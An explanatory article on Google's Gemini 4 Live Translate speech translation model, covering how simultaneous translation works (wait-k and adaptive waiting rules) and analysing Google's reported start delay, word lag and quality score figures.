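# Gemini 4 Live Translate: Google's real-time speech translation model

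## What is Gemini 4 Live Translate?

Gemini 4 Live Translate is a Google model that translates speech in one language into speech in another, starting before the speaker has finished. *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced the model on Google's blog on 2 December 2026, and Google began rolling it out the same day. The model belongs to Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models, and succeeds Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which came out in June 2026.

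GeekRadar's *Google Translate starts speaking sooner* (2026) describes a Google demonstration in which English is translated to Hindi during a river tour in Chicago. Suppose the guide speaks English and one visitor understands Hindi best. The visitor opens the Live translate tab in the Google Translate app on a phone, picks the guide's language (or lets the app detect it), picks Hindi as the language to hear, and puts on headphones. *Google Translate accélère la traduction en direct avec Gemini 4* (Aubard, 2026) gives these steps, and *Google Translate Just Got Faster on iPhone With Gemini 4* (Blake, 2026) adds that any headphones will work. The phone then picks up the guide's voice, and a Hindi voice plays in the headphones a few seconds behind. The guide does not have to pause, and the other passengers hear only the guide.

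The model accepts only audio and returns audio and text. Google says it covers more than 70 languages. These facts come from Google's model card, a short document describing a model's basis, uses, limits and safety checks. TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live Translate* (2026), a business directory entry, reports the card's contents. The spoken translation is the main output. Google's developer reference page for the June model, *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*, describes the text as a transcript.

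Gemini 4 Live Translate builds mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, an earlier general model, despite the 4 in its name. The *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate) Model Card* (2026), from Google DeepMind, the laboratory that develops Gemini, lists the same base for the predecessor. The new model's card also lists a context window (the amount of material the model can take into account at one time) of up to 128,000 tokens and an output of up to 64,000. Tokens are the small units into which a model divides sound or text.

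### Gemini 4 Live and the 0.39 seconds

Google released Gemini 4 Live Translate on the same day as Gemini 4 Live, a conversational model that answers the person talking to it. Google groups the two as Gemini 4 Audio, and both build mainly on Gemini 3 Pro. If a passenger on the boat asks "What time do we get back?", Gemini 4 Live tries to answer the question, while Gemini 4 Live Translate translates it into Hindi.

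The inputs differ too. Gemini 4 Live accepts images, video and text as well as audio, as TrustList's *Gemini 4 Live* (2026) reports from the shared model card, so it can respond to what a phone's camera shows. Google's *Live translation with Gemini Live API*, a guide to the June translation model, says the company restricts a translator to audio to keep the delay down. (Developers use the Gemini Live API to stream audio to and from Google's real-time models.) According to the same guide, a conversational model can run searches, call outside software and follow a developer's instructions, but the June translator could do none of this. A developer could choose the target language and set a few switches, but couldn't tell it to be formal, say, or to keep to a company's preferred vocabulary.

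Much of the launch coverage led with a response time of 0.39 seconds. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*, reports this figure only for Gemini 4 Live, and as less than a third of the response time of Gemini 3.8 Live, the conversational model of September 2026. The figure comes from Google's own tests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *谷歌发布两款Gemini 4语音模型，实时翻译起播缩至不到 2 秒* (2026), defines it as the time from when the model receives a request to the first sound of its reply. Even with Gemini 4 Live, a whole task can therefore take much longer than 0.39 seconds.

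Some reports confuse the two models. Faisal (2026) writes in the opening summary of *Google Launches Gemini 4 Live and Live Translate* that both models cut response times to 0.39 seconds, but attributes the figure correctly in the body of the article. Other reports distinguish them. The headline of *グーグル、音声AIモデル「Gemini 4 Live」など発表* (2026), a Japanese report from ケータイ Watch, lists the 0.39-second response and the shorter wait for translation separately, and Aubard states that the 0.39 seconds does not describe the delay in Google Translate.

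The figure could not apply to translation anyway, because the two measurements start at different points. A conversational model has the whole request before it answers. For a translator, Google measures the start delay, from the speaker's first sound to the first sound of the translation. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, 0.39 seconds is enough time for one word, which is rarely enough to translate from. In Google's tests, Gemini 4 Live Translate had a start delay of 1.83 seconds. As Blake notes, that too is only the wait for the first translated audio, and a full sentence takes longer.

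### Basic terms

The source language is the one the speaker uses, and the target language is the one the listener hears. On the Chicago boat, the source is English and the target is Hindi. Together, the two languages make a language pair. A directed pair also specifies which language is the source, which matters because a system may translate English into Hindi better than Hindi into English.

Speech translation can be turn-based or simultaneous. A turn-based system waits until the speaker pauses, then translates what it has. Most speech translation systems work this way, according to PPC Land's (2026) report on the June model. The method suits a short exchange at a hotel desk, where people take turns anyway, but it works badly on a tour. If the guide talks for twenty seconds without a break, the visitor waits that long for the translation to start, then needs perhaps another twenty seconds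 to hear it, while the guide moves on to the next building. Conversation is also difficult, because people interrupt, hesitate and change course mid-sentence. 新智元's *谷歌干掉了“等你说完才翻译”！70+语言边听边译* (2026), a Chinese article about the June model, compares using such a system to talking over a walkie-talkie.

Gemini 4 Live Translate is a simultaneous translation system, which means it starts translating before the speaker has finished, as human interpreters do at international conferences. The translation always lags behind the speaker, so the listener hears the end of it after the speaker has stopped. The model's predecessor was also simultaneous and typically stayed a few seconds behind the speaker, according to MultiLingual's *Google Launches Gemini 3.5 Live Translate With Real-Time Speech-to-Speech Capabilities*.

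A developer can build a speech translation system as a cascade, in which one system transcribes the speech, another translates the text, and a third reads the result aloud. Developers can test and replace each system separately, and they can read the intermediate text to find where a mistake arose. But each system receives only the output of the one before it. Suppose the guide says that the crew raised a bridge, and the first system writes "razed", which sounds the same but means "demolished". The second system can't check the audio, and the sentence still makes sense, so the visitor hears that the crew tore the bridge down. Plain text also omits the speaker's pitch, pace and emphasis, so the third system can't reproduce them.

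A direct speech-to-speech model takes in audio and produces translated audio, without separate systems in between. It does not have to transcribe the source sentence first, and it can in principle preserve how a person spoke as well as what they said. It can still mishear, and its mistakes are harder to trace because there may be no intermediate text to inspect. Google calls the June model "audio-to-audio", which puts it in this class, and the new model has the same inputs and outputs. The transcript is not evidence against this, because a model can produce text alongside its audio without using that text to make the translation.

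The two distinctions are independent, so a listener can't tell how long the wait will be just from knowing that a model is direct. A cascade can be simultaneous if each of its parts works on fragments as they arrive, and a direct model can be turn-based if it waits for a pause.

### Why speed and accuracy conflict

The meaning of a sentence often depends on words that come late in it, so a translator that speaks early has less context. For example, the German sentence "Ich habe den Schlüssel im Hotel verloren" is word for word "I have the key in the hotel lost", but English puts the verb near the front, as in "I lost the key at the hotel". Until the last word arrives, the speaker might also have found the key ("gefunden") or left it there ("gelassen"). A simultaneous system can wait for the verb and fall behind, or it can guess the verb and risk telling the listener the opposite of what the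 speaker said. 新智元 describes the same trade-off in the June model, where a longer wait gives more context, while an immediate start keeps pace with the speaker but may get the second half of the sentence wrong. The choice is harder for speech than for subtitles, because a program can correct a subtitle on the screen, but a spoken mistake needs a spoken correction, which takes more time. A system can also start quickly and still have to wait, since it can translate "Ich" as "I" almost at once but then needs the verb. This is why GeekRadar warns that a single speed figure cannot show how well a translator balances speed and accuracy.

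### The available evidence

Four kinds of source describe the model, and Google produced three of them. The first is Li and Crew's product launch announcement, for which Google chose the results to present. According to McNeal, the announcement says that the start delay has fallen from over three seconds to under two, that accuracy has improved, and that the model outperforms other systems on start time, voice naturalness, similarity to the original speaker and voice consistency.

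The model card is the better source for what the model accepts, what it returns and what it builds on. Google also states known limitations in such cards. *Model cards*, the page where Google DeepMind collects these documents, describes them as "simple, structured overviews" of a model's design and evaluation. The cards can change after publication. Google DeepMind's list shows that it updated the card for the June model on 26 August 2026, by which time the card also covered two transcription models.

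The main source for measurements is Google DeepMind's evaluation report. According to GeekRadar, Google ran 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs through the Gemini Live API. This is a reasonable way to compare models under the same conditions, but it is a weaker guide to how well translation will work for the visitor on the boat, with an engine running and a patchy mobile connection. The 12 pairs are also a small fraction of those possible with more than 70 languages.

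Press reports appeared between 2 and 4 December. McNeal, Blake, Aubard and 凤凰网科技 repeat Google's claims and usefully explain the figures, but report no tests of their own. Their agreement on a number doesn't confirm it, because they all got it from Google. GeekRadar did no testing either, but it read the evaluation report as well as the announcement and found a second delay figure that the other four omit. This figure is the word lag, the average time from the end of a source word to the start of its counterpart in the translated audio. The word lag had increased since the June model, even though the start delay had decreased.

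Google's documents on the June model contain more detail about how a live translator behaves than the launch coverage of its successor does. The two models appear to share a general design, so the documents are good evidence about that design, but they are poor evidence about the new model's speed, accuracy or particular faults, which Google set out to change.

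## How can a model translate speech before the speaker has finished?

A simultaneous translator processes speech in very short chunks, and after each one it either waits for more speech or outputs part of the translation. A phone or computer cuts the incoming sound into chunks, software converts them into tokens, the model produces tokens for the translation (or for silence), and a decoder turns those into sound. This cycle repeats several times a second. Google has published little about how Gemini 4 Live Translate carries out these steps, so the best guide is detailed research on a few comparable systems, including one of Google's own from 2025.

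### From sound to tokens and back

In its developer guide for the June model, Google asks for audio in chunks of 100 milliseconds, with 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second. At 150 words a minute, an average word lasts 0.4 seconds, so a chunk usually contains only part of a word. Longer chunks would mean fewer messages over the network, but the app has to fill a chunk before sending it. With one-second chunks, the opening sound of a sentence would leave the phone almost a second late. Google recommends 100 milliseconds as the best balance on its reference page for cloud customers. The connection stays open in both directions, so translated audio can arrive while the app is still sending new speech.

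A language model can't efficiently handle thousands of sound measurements a second, so speech models compress them into tokens. One common method is residual vector quantization. For each slice of sound, the software picks the closest match from a fixed list of patterns, then picks the pattern from another list that best corrects the remaining error, and repeats the correction for a few rounds. This is like recording 7.38 metres as 7, plus 0.3, plus 0.08. The method produces a grid of tokens, with time along one side and level of detail along the other. According to a summary on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us, Google Research's 2025 system uses such grids and works in steps of 100 milliseconds.

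Hibiki, a translation model from the Paris laboratory Kyutai, is one example. Labiausse, Mazaré and colleagues introduced it in *High-Fidelity Simultaneous Speech-To-Speech Translation* (2025) and tested it on French and English. Hibiki treats the speaker's voice and the translated voice as two synchronised streams. For each slice of time, it takes in tokens for what the speaker has just said and produces tokens for what the listener will hear. A large network first summarises everything up to that moment and predicts a piece of text. A smaller network then produces the audio tokens for the slice, one level of detail at a time. When it is too early to speak, those tokens represent silence. Hibiki is therefore a direct speech-to-speech model that also writes text.

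The decoder converts the audio tokens into a sound wave. With the June model, the app receives the wave at 24,000 measurements per second and can play each piece as it arrives.

### The wait-k rule

The simplest rule keeps the translation a fixed number of words behind the speaker. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, proposed such a rule, called wait-k, for translating text. The system waits for the first k words of the source sentence, then produces one word of translation for each new word that comes in. By the time it chooses target word number t, it has received this many source words:

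g(t) = min(k + t − 1, n)

Here n is the number of words in the source sentence. The formula takes the smaller of the two numbers because the system can't receive more words than the sentence contains. Once the system has received the last source word, it produces the rest of the translation with the full sentence available.

The German sentence "Ich habe den Schlüssel im Hotel verloren" has seven words, so n is 7. Its English translation, "I lost the key at the hotel", also has seven. The table shows what the system has received when it must produce each English word, for a small k and a large one.

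| t | English word | Source words received, k = 2 | Source words received, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | 2 (Ich habe) | 6 (all but "verloren") |
| 2 | lost | 3 (Ich habe den) | 7 (whole sentence) |
| 3 | the | 4 (Ich habe den Schlüssel) | 7 |
| 4 | key | 5 (Ich habe den Schlüssel im) | 7 |
| 5 | at | 6 (all but "verloren") | 7 |
| 6 | the | 7 (whole sentence) | 7 |
| 7 | hotel | 7 | 7 |

With k = 2, the system has to produce the English verb after hearing only "Ich habe den" ("I have the"), before the speaker has mentioned the key or what happened to it. With k = 6, the system hears "verloren" in time. Six is the smallest value that works, because the verb is source word 7 and the translation needs it at t = 2, so k + 2 − 1 must be at least 7. But a larger k means a longer silence before the translation starts. At 0.4 seconds a word, the translation can start after 0.8 seconds with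 k = 2 and after 2.4 seconds with k = 6, in a sentence that takes only 2.8 seconds to say.

No single k suits every sentence. If the speaker says "Ich habe den Schlüssel gestern Abend nach dem Essen im Hotel verloren" ("I lost the key at the hotel last night after dinner"), the verb "verloren" is word 12, so k would have to be 11. In "Ich sehe den Schlüssel im Hotel" ("I see the key at the hotel"), the verb comes second, so k = 1 would be enough, and a system with k = 6 would needlessly wait for the entire sentence.

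A small k is usable only because a model can learn to guess. Many earlier systems gave incomplete sentences to a model trained on complete ones. Ma and colleagues trained theirs on incomplete source sentences from the start, so it learned what tends to come next. One of their Chinese examples reads, word for word, "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". With k = 2, the model produced "met" when it had received only "Bush president in Moscow", because the training data contained many sentences with that opening and that verb.

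This training made a large difference at short delays. Ma and colleagues scored English translations of a set of Chinese sentences with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations. With k = 3, their model scored 36.7, while a model trained on complete sentences but following the same rule scored 30.2. Ordinary translation, with the complete sentence available, scored 43.2, so starting early still lowered quality. At k = 9, the two training methods were only about one point apart.

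The guesses were often wrong, however. Bilingual evaluators checked 100 sentences translated from German into English at each setting:

| k | Sentences with at least one guessed word | Guessed words that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44% | 26% |
| 5 | 27% | 56% |
| 7 | 8% | 60% |

The last accuracy figure is based on only eight sentences. Word order makes one direction of a language pair harder than the other. In the opposite direction, from English to German, the model guessed in 28% of sentences at k = 3 and in none at k = 7, because English puts the verb early and German usually puts it later.

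Some guesses were well supported by earlier words. In a German sentence about deadlock in Congress, the model produced "agreed" three words before the verb "einigen" arrived, because the earlier word "sich" strongly suggested it. Other guesses only reflected what usually comes next. Ma and colleagues gave the model a Chinese sentence in which American authorities feel concerned about a missing Saudi reporter, and with k = 3 it translated the feeling correctly before reaching the word for it. When they changed the last word to "dissatisfied", the translation was still "very concerned". The English was fluent, so a listener would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. With k = 5, the model waited long enough to translate the changed sentence correctly.

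Sometimes the model can't reasonably guess what the speaker will say next. An English sentence can end with "since the founding of new China", but Chinese has to place that phrase near the beginning. With k = 3, the model put "in recent years" there instead. Ma and colleagues concluded that no wait-k system could handle the sentence and that a good rule would wait until the end before translating it.

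A fixed rule also falls behind when the translation is longer than the original. English needs about 1.25 words for each Chinese word, so for a 20-word Chinese sentence, a system with k = 3 still has eight English words to deliver when the speaker stops. To keep up, Ma and colleagues had the system produce an extra word at regular intervals, giving five English words for every four Chinese ones. Extra words are easy to show on a screen, but in a spoken translation the delay grows unless the speech is faster or the wording is shorter.

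### Rules that adapt to the sentence

An adaptive rule lets the wait vary. At every step the system either reads (takes in more of the source) or writes (produces more of the translation). For the sentence about the key, a system with a good rule would write "I", read on as far as "verloren", then write the rest.

Gu and colleagues built a system of this kind in 2017. They kept a model trained on complete sentences and added a second one that chose when to read and when to write. The second model learned by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results. Ma and colleagues adapted the system for comparison and found the training extremely fragile. The system also tended to read several words in a row and then write several, so the translation came in bursts.

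Another approach uses information that the translation model already produces. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, calculate how heavily each output word draws on each part of the input. Papi and colleagues used these weights in a 2023 method called AlignAtt, which *NAIST Simultaneous Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2024* (2024) describes. If the next word of the translation depends only on the most recent piece of audio, the system pauses for more, because that audio may be incomplete. A speaker who has just said "Schlüssel" (key) may be about to finish the word "Schlüsselbund" (bunch of keys). Developers can adjust how much audio counts as recent, and a larger amount makes the system slower but less likely to translate an incomplete word.

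Newer systems build the choice between waiting and writing into the translation model itself, so they don't need a separate component to make it. *Streaming Translation and Transcription Through Speech-to-Text Causal Alignment* (2026) presents Hikari, a model that turns speech into translated text. Like any language model, Hikari gives each possible next token a probability, but one of its tokens means "wait", so uncertainty about the next word leads directly to a pause. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose Hikari has received "Ich habe den Schlüssel im Hotel" and has written "I". It might give "lost" a probability of 25%, "left" 20%, "found" 10% and the wait token 40%, with the remainder spread over other words. Waiting is the most probable option, so it waits. After "verloren", the probability of "lost" might rise to 90%, and Hikari writes it.

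The method is especially useful for translating between English and Japanese. English usually gives the subject and main verb early, while Japanese puts the verb at the end, so a system may have to hold a word for a long time before using it or wait a long time for one it needs. One stage of Hikari's training also teaches it to reduce its delay and catch up after falling behind, which the basic wait-k rule can't do.

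Hibiki produces audio for every slice of time and waits by producing silence instead of using a wait token. Labiausse and colleagues report that, once trained, it needs only ordinary random sampling from its output probabilities, with no extra program to control the timing. This makes it simple enough to translate several speakers in a batch or to run on a device in real time.

### How training data teach a model to wait

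A model can learn good timing only from examples that have good timing. Recordings of skilled interpreters, matched with the original speech, would be ideal, but far too few exist. Ordinary translations are plentiful, but they don't show how much of a sentence a translator needs to hear before starting.

The NAIST system, from the Nara Institute of Science and Technology in Japan, used artificial examples to fill part of this gap. Its developers generated the examples with a model that translates complete sentences. Each example pairs the opening of an English sentence with as much of the German, Japanese or Chinese translation as that opening supports. The developers then trained their speech model further on these pairs. According to *NAIST Simultaneous Speech Translation System for IWSLT 2024*, such training gives better translations at short delays than training on complete sentences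 alone. Ma and colleagues had found the same with wait-k.

Hibiki's developers worked out a suitable delay for each word, using a procedure described in *NaturalFlow* (2026), which builds on Hibiki. They gave a text translation model the source sentence one piece at a time and, after each piece, recorded the probability the model assigned to the next word of the known translation. A sharp rise in that probability indicates that the latest piece contained the information needed to translate the word.

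For the word "lost" in the example, the probabilities might look like this:

| Source received so far | Probability of "lost" after "I" |
|---|---|
| Ich habe | 2% |
| Ich habe den | 2% |
| Ich habe den Schlüssel | 5% |
| Ich habe den Schlüssel im | 5% |
| Ich habe den Schlüssel im Hotel | 6% |
| Ich habe den Schlüssel im Hotel verloren | 90% |

These numbers are also invented. The procedure compares logarithms of the probabilities, so the size of a rise depends on the ratio between two rows. "Schlüssel" multiplies the probability by 2.5, because people sometimes lose keys, but "verloren" multiplies it by 15. The procedure therefore links "lost" to "verloren" without a dictionary or any rule of German grammar, even though the two words are at opposite ends of their sentences. If the early part of a sentence made the verb almost certain, the rise would come sooner, and the training example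 would teach the model to speak before the verb arrived.

The developers then use these links to time the translated speech, inserting silence before any word that would otherwise come too early. In the example, the English voice says "I" soon after "Ich", stays silent until the end of "verloren", and then says "lost the key at the hotel". After training on many such examples, Hibiki reproduces the pattern with new speech. Its delay comes entirely from the silences in its training data, so longer silences would make it more cautious and less likely to guess.

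This method makes the translated speech halting. In the example, the listener hears "I", then about two seconds of silence, then the rest in a rush. *NaturalFlow* attributes Hibiki's many pauses to this kind of training and argues that such broken speech is tiring to follow. It adds a training stage in which an AI system compares different translations and the model learns to favour the more fluent ones. This is meant to shorten the pauses without making the translation less accurate or slower overall. In the example, the model could hold back "I" until the verb was close. The sentence would start later but sound more natural, so the translation that starts soonest isn't necessarily the best to listen to.

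### Google's own streaming system

In November 2025, Google Research described its own system, a single model that translates in the speaker's own voice with a two-second delay (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025, *Real-time speech-to-speech translation*). The model was already running in Google Meet, the company's video-calling service, and on the Pixel 10 phone, according to Slator's *Google Reveals ‘Secret Sauce’ Behind Its AI Live Speech Translation*.

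The summary on joshuaberkowitz.us describes a pair of Transformer networks, one that takes in the source speech as a stream and one that produces the translation as a stream. During training, Google could adjust the lookahead, the amount of later speech the model receives before it has to translate a given moment. The standard delay was two seconds for most languages. This resembles wait-k, but with the delay measured in seconds instead of words. At 150 words a minute, a speaker says five words in two seconds, one fewer than the model needs to translate the sentence about the key.

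The rule may have been more flexible than that comparison suggests. Niklas Blum, a director of product management at Google, told heise online in *Google Real-Time Translator* that the model determines when to output the translation. The two accounts could both be true if the delay was typically two seconds but the model could vary it, though neither gives the exact rule. Blum also said that the system combined specialised translation models with Gemini for generating speech, so it was not simply an early version of the current translator.

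### What Google discloses about the current model

Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate* says that the June translator speaks continuously and balances waiting for more context against keeping up with the speaker, but it doesn't explain how. Google's guide lists no setting that would have let developers change that balance, such as a longer wait for a medical appointment or a shorter one for casual conversation.

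According to TrustList, the new model's card says little about how it works beyond its Gemini 3 Pro base and its limits of 128,000 tokens of context and 64,000 of output. The 4 in the name may refer to something else on the card. TrustList's entry for Gemini 4 Live, the conversational model, says it has extra abilities from Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The translator's entry doesn't mention Hydrogen, so it is unclear whether the translator has those abilities too.

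The June model's limits were nearly identical, at 131,072 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens according to Google's reference page. For that model's architecture and training data, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro. That card describes a general-purpose model and doesn't explain how Google trained the June model to translate speech.

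The model's context window of 128,000 tokens limits how much earlier speech the model can use, but doesn't determine how long it waits before translating. A large window could help it translate a name or an ambiguous word consistently with something the speaker said much earlier, but it can't provide a German verb that the speaker hasn't said yet. The number of minutes of speech that fit in the window depends on how many tokens the model uses for each second of audio.

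The reported contents of the new card don't include that rate, the rule for waiting, how Google aligned the training speech, or whether the model predicts text before audio, as Hibiki does. The new model runs through the same Gemini Live API as its predecessor, so it probably receives audio in similar short chunks, and it must represent that audio as tokens in some form. It probably also uses a learned rule for waiting, since recent research systems use one and Google's 2025 system reportedly chose its own timing. It is unknown whether that rule resembles Hikari's wait token, Hibiki's silences or something else.

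GeekRadar reports that Google measured a start delay of 1.83 seconds and an average word lag of 4.81 seconds. A pure wait-k system would stay a roughly constant distance behind the speaker when the two languages have similar word order and length, so the difference is consistent with a model that starts early and then waits when it needs to. But a wait-k system could produce a similar gap if the translation were longer than the original or the word order differed.

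## How fast and how accurate is it?

In Google DeepMind's own test, Gemini 4 Live Translate started sooner than its predecessor and translated more accurately, but ran further behind the speaker. GeekRadar gives these averages from the evaluation report:

| Measure | Gemini 3.5 Live Translate | Gemini 4 Live Translate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start delay | 3.20 seconds | 1.83 seconds | 1.37 seconds shorter (43%) |
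| Word lag | 4.00 seconds | 4.81 seconds | 0.81 seconds longer (20%) |
| Quality score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.10 higher |

The new model takes 57% as long to start, which Google describes as "nearly half the time", a phrase McNeal repeats. Its word lag of 4.81 seconds is about 12 words at 150 words a minute, compared with 10 for the June model, so when the visitor on the Chicago boat hears the Hindi for "bridge", the guide is typically 12 words further on. GeekRadar points out that the lag is an average distance behind the speaker and doesn't grow by 4.81 seconds with every word.

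Google ran 1,500 speech segments in 12 language pairs through the Gemini Live API, or 125 segments per pair if it divided them evenly. GeekRadar names English to Hindi, English to Japanese and German to English among them. These three are hard to translate simultaneously because the verb often comes at a different point in the sentence in each language.

### How Google measures the delays

GeekRadar's definitions of the two delays match those in the June model card, where Google DeepMind also explained how it measures them. For the start delay, it uses voice activity detection, software that detects when a recording contains speech, to find the first speech in the original and in the translation.

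This method doesn't account for what the first sound means. A translation that opens with "Well" gets the same start delay as one that opens at the same moment with the subject of the sentence. A developer could therefore shorten the measured delay by training a model to say something harmless early. There is no evidence that Google did this, but the possibility is a good reason to want another measure.

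The word lag is harder to calculate. Google matches words in the original with their counterparts in the translation, such as "Schlüssel" with "key", and averages the delay over all the matches:

word lag = [(b₁ − e₁) + (b₂ − e₂) + … + (bₘ − eₘ)] / m

Here m is the number of matched words, e is the time a source word ends, and b is the time its counterpart begins. Words the translator leaves out have no counterpart and don't count, so a system could improve its word lag by skipping half a sentence to catch up.

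Guessing a word before the speaker says it also lowers the measured word lag. At 0.4 seconds a word, a speaker saying "Ich habe den Schlüssel im Hotel verloren" finishes the verb "verloren" ("lost") after 2.8 seconds. A system that guesses "lost" and says it after 1.5 seconds has a lag of minus 1.3 seconds on that word. A short word lag is good only if the translation is also complete and correct, so the figure needs a quality score beside it.

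The start delay and the word lag can't be compared directly, because the start delay is measured from the beginning of the speech and the word lag from the end of each word. If the opening word lasts 0.4 seconds and its translation comes first in the output, the new model's start delay of 1.83 seconds means a lag of 1.43 seconds on that word. Its average lag is 4.81 seconds, more than three times as long. For the June model, the same calculation gives a lag of 2.80 seconds on the opening word, and the average is 4.00 seconds. The new model therefore starts sooner than the June model but then falls further behind the speaker.

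### How a translation can start sooner and finish later

Suppose a speaker starts at zero and says five words, which end at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 seconds. This is slow for real speech, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Two imaginary systems translate the words in the same order:

| Source word | Ends at | System A says it at | A's lag | System B says it at | B's lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | 3.2 s | 2.2 s | 1.8 s | 0.8 s |
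| 2 | 2 s | 5.5 s | 3.5 s | 6.5 s | 4.5 s |
| 3 | 3 s | 7.0 s | 4.0 s | 8.0 s | 5.0 s |
| 4 | 4 s | 8.5 s | 4.5 s | 9.5 s | 5.5 s |
| 5 | 5 s | 10.0 s | 5.0 s | 11.0 s | 6.0 s |
| Average | | | 3.84 s | | 4.36 s |

System B starts 1.4 seconds before system A, but it then takes 4.7 seconds to get to its next word, while A takes 2.3. That puts B one second behind A, where it stays until the end of the sentence.

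The averages differ by only 0.52 seconds because B's quick first word offsets part of the later delay. Without that word, the averages would be 4.25 seconds for A and 5.25 for B. The same thing may have happened in Google's test. In a 20-word segment, if the new model says the first word 1.37 seconds sooner, the other 19 have to come about 0.92 seconds later to raise the average by 0.81 seconds. The lag in the middle of a speech may therefore have grown by slightly more than the published 0.81 seconds.

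Both imaginary systems also fall further behind as they go, because they take 1.5 seconds per word and the speaker takes one. A real system that did this throughout a long talk would end up minutes behind.

### Why the word lag may have grown

The averages don't identify a cause. The most likely one is that the new model speaks the opening words as soon as it is safe to and then waits longer for the rest, as system B does. This would account for all three changes, since waiting longer gives the model more context and so reduces errors. It would also fit the gains Google reports for languages with different word order, where context matters most.

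The new model may also leave less out. Suppose the guide says, "This bridge, which the city rebuilt in 1920, still opens for sailing boats." A translator that drops the part about rebuilding gets to the sailing boats two or three seconds sooner, which shortens its word lag, but the omission lowers its quality score. Translating the whole sentence would make both the lag and the score higher, and both rose in Google's figures.

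The new model's speech could also add to the delay, which would build up over a segment if the June model often hurried to catch up and the new one keeps a more natural pace. McNeal reports that Google claims natural voice quality for the new model, and Google DeepMind was already checking the June model for choppy audio. But slower speech wouldn't change the wording, so it can't explain the better quality score.

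Slower computing seems less likely, because the two models share a base and a model that needed more time for each step would probably also have started later. But Google may run the two models differently, so their speeds could still differ.

Timings for individual words would help identify the cause of the lag. If the lag jumps near the start of a sentence and then stays level, the model is probably waiting for context. If it climbs steadily, the translation is longer than the original or spoken more slowly. Developers with access to the Gemini Live API could measure this by recording both audio streams.

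### What the quality score means

GeekRadar says the quality score comes from an automated evaluation of translation errors. Google DeepMind probably used AutoMQM, the method it named for the June model. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error in a translation and record its type and seriousness. AutoMQM has a language model do the marking instead. A common version of MQM counts one point for a minor error and five for a major one.

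In the earlier example about the key, "I lost key at the hotel" is missing an article, a minor error with a one-point penalty. "I found the key at the hotel" has six of its seven words right, or 86%, but it reverses the meaning, a major error with a five-point penalty.

This is why GeekRadar warns against reading 0.64 as the percentage of words translated correctly. It isn't the percentage of correct sentences either. Without the formula that turns errors into a score between 0 and 1, we can't say what the number means in everyday terms. It is useful for comparing systems that Google scored the same way, and the new model scores clearly better than the old one.

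The improvement is too large to be luck in the choice of segments. Scores between 0 and 1 can have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they spread) of at most 0.5. If the published figure is an average over 1,500 independent segments, its standard error is at most:

0.5 / √1500 ≈ 0.013

The usual 95% margin of error for the difference between two such averages is then at most about 0.04, which is less than the 0.10 rise in the score. The true margin is probably smaller, because both models translated the same segments. It would be larger if many segments came from the same few speakers.

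The automated judge is a bigger concern, because a larger sample doesn't correct for a mistake it makes repeatedly. Ma and colleagues found that a model translating too early can produce fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. If the judge misses some of these errors, the comparison is still fair as long as both models make them equally often, but the new model's score is too high if it makes more of them. Having bilingual people check even a few hundred segments would show whether this is a problem.

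AutoMQM also works on text, so Google presumably scored a transcript of the translated speech. A mispronounced name or a flat voice wouldn't affect that score. Google DeepMind evaluated the June model's sound separately, checking for choppy audio, a voice that drifts during a session, and stray noises.

According to McNeal, Google claimed at launch that the model is on the Pareto frontier of translation quality and latency, meaning that no other system in the comparison is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Whether the new model beats Google's old one on both measures depends on which delay counts as latency. It does if latency means start delay, but if latency means word lag, the new model is more accurate and the old one is quicker.

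### Languages with different word order

Google reports better results for language pairs with very different word order, such as English and Hindi. GeekRadar gives no separate figures for these pairs, so the size of the gain is unclear.

Hindi normally puts the verb last. "The guide sees the old bridge near the station" becomes, word for word, "guide station near old bridge sees". At 0.4 seconds a word, the English "sees" ends after 1.2 seconds and the whole sentence ends after 3.6. The translator has to hear "station" before it can finish the Hindi sentence with the verb, so even a perfect translator with no processing time would have a lag of at least 2.4 seconds on "sees".

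Some of the word lag on such a pair therefore comes from grammar, and a faster computer couldn't remove it. The average of 4.81 seconds also depends on which 12 pairs Google chose. Spanish and Portuguese have similar word order, so someone translating between them might well have a shorter lag, though the average doesn't show how much shorter.

The start of a Hindi sentence can depend on the verb as well. Hindi puts the word "ne" after "guide" in "The guide saw the bridge", but not in "The guide sees the bridge". A translator can say "guide" at once but needs the verb before continuing. A start delay of 1.83 seconds is long enough for four English words, so the model would have received the verb here before it started speaking, but not with a longer subject such as "The guide at the front of the boat".

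Hindi-to-English translation poses the same problem as the German sentence about the key, so a better result from English to Hindi is weak evidence of how well the model translates Hindi into English.

Chance also matters more for a single language pair than for the whole test. With 125 segments, the same worst-case calculation as before gives a margin of up to 0.12 on the difference between the two models, so an improvement of 0.10 on one pair might be luck. The gain is more convincing if it appears across several pairs with different word order, as Google's general description implies it does.

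### Talks and conversations

The new model suits someone listening to a long talk. A steady lag does little harm because the listener doesn't have to reply, and the improved accuracy is valuable because the listener usually can't ask the speaker to repeat anything. The faster start matters much less, since it saves 1.37 seconds only once in a 40-minute lecture without long breaks.

The lag becomes noticeable when the speech refers to something the listener can see. If a guide on a boat moving at 8 kilometres an hour says "on your left", the boat travels about 11 metres before the visitor hears the translation. With the June model, it would have travelled about 9. The visitor will probably find the right building either way. The lag may be more awkward in a lecture hall, where the speaker can change the slide before the listener hears the translation for the previous one, and the rest of the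 audience laughs at a joke before the listener hears it.

Conversation is more sensitive to delay. Google's *How AI made Meet’s language translation possible* says that older cascades often took 10 to 20 seconds, which made natural conversation impossible. Both Gemini models are much faster, but in each exchange the question and the answer both have to be translated.

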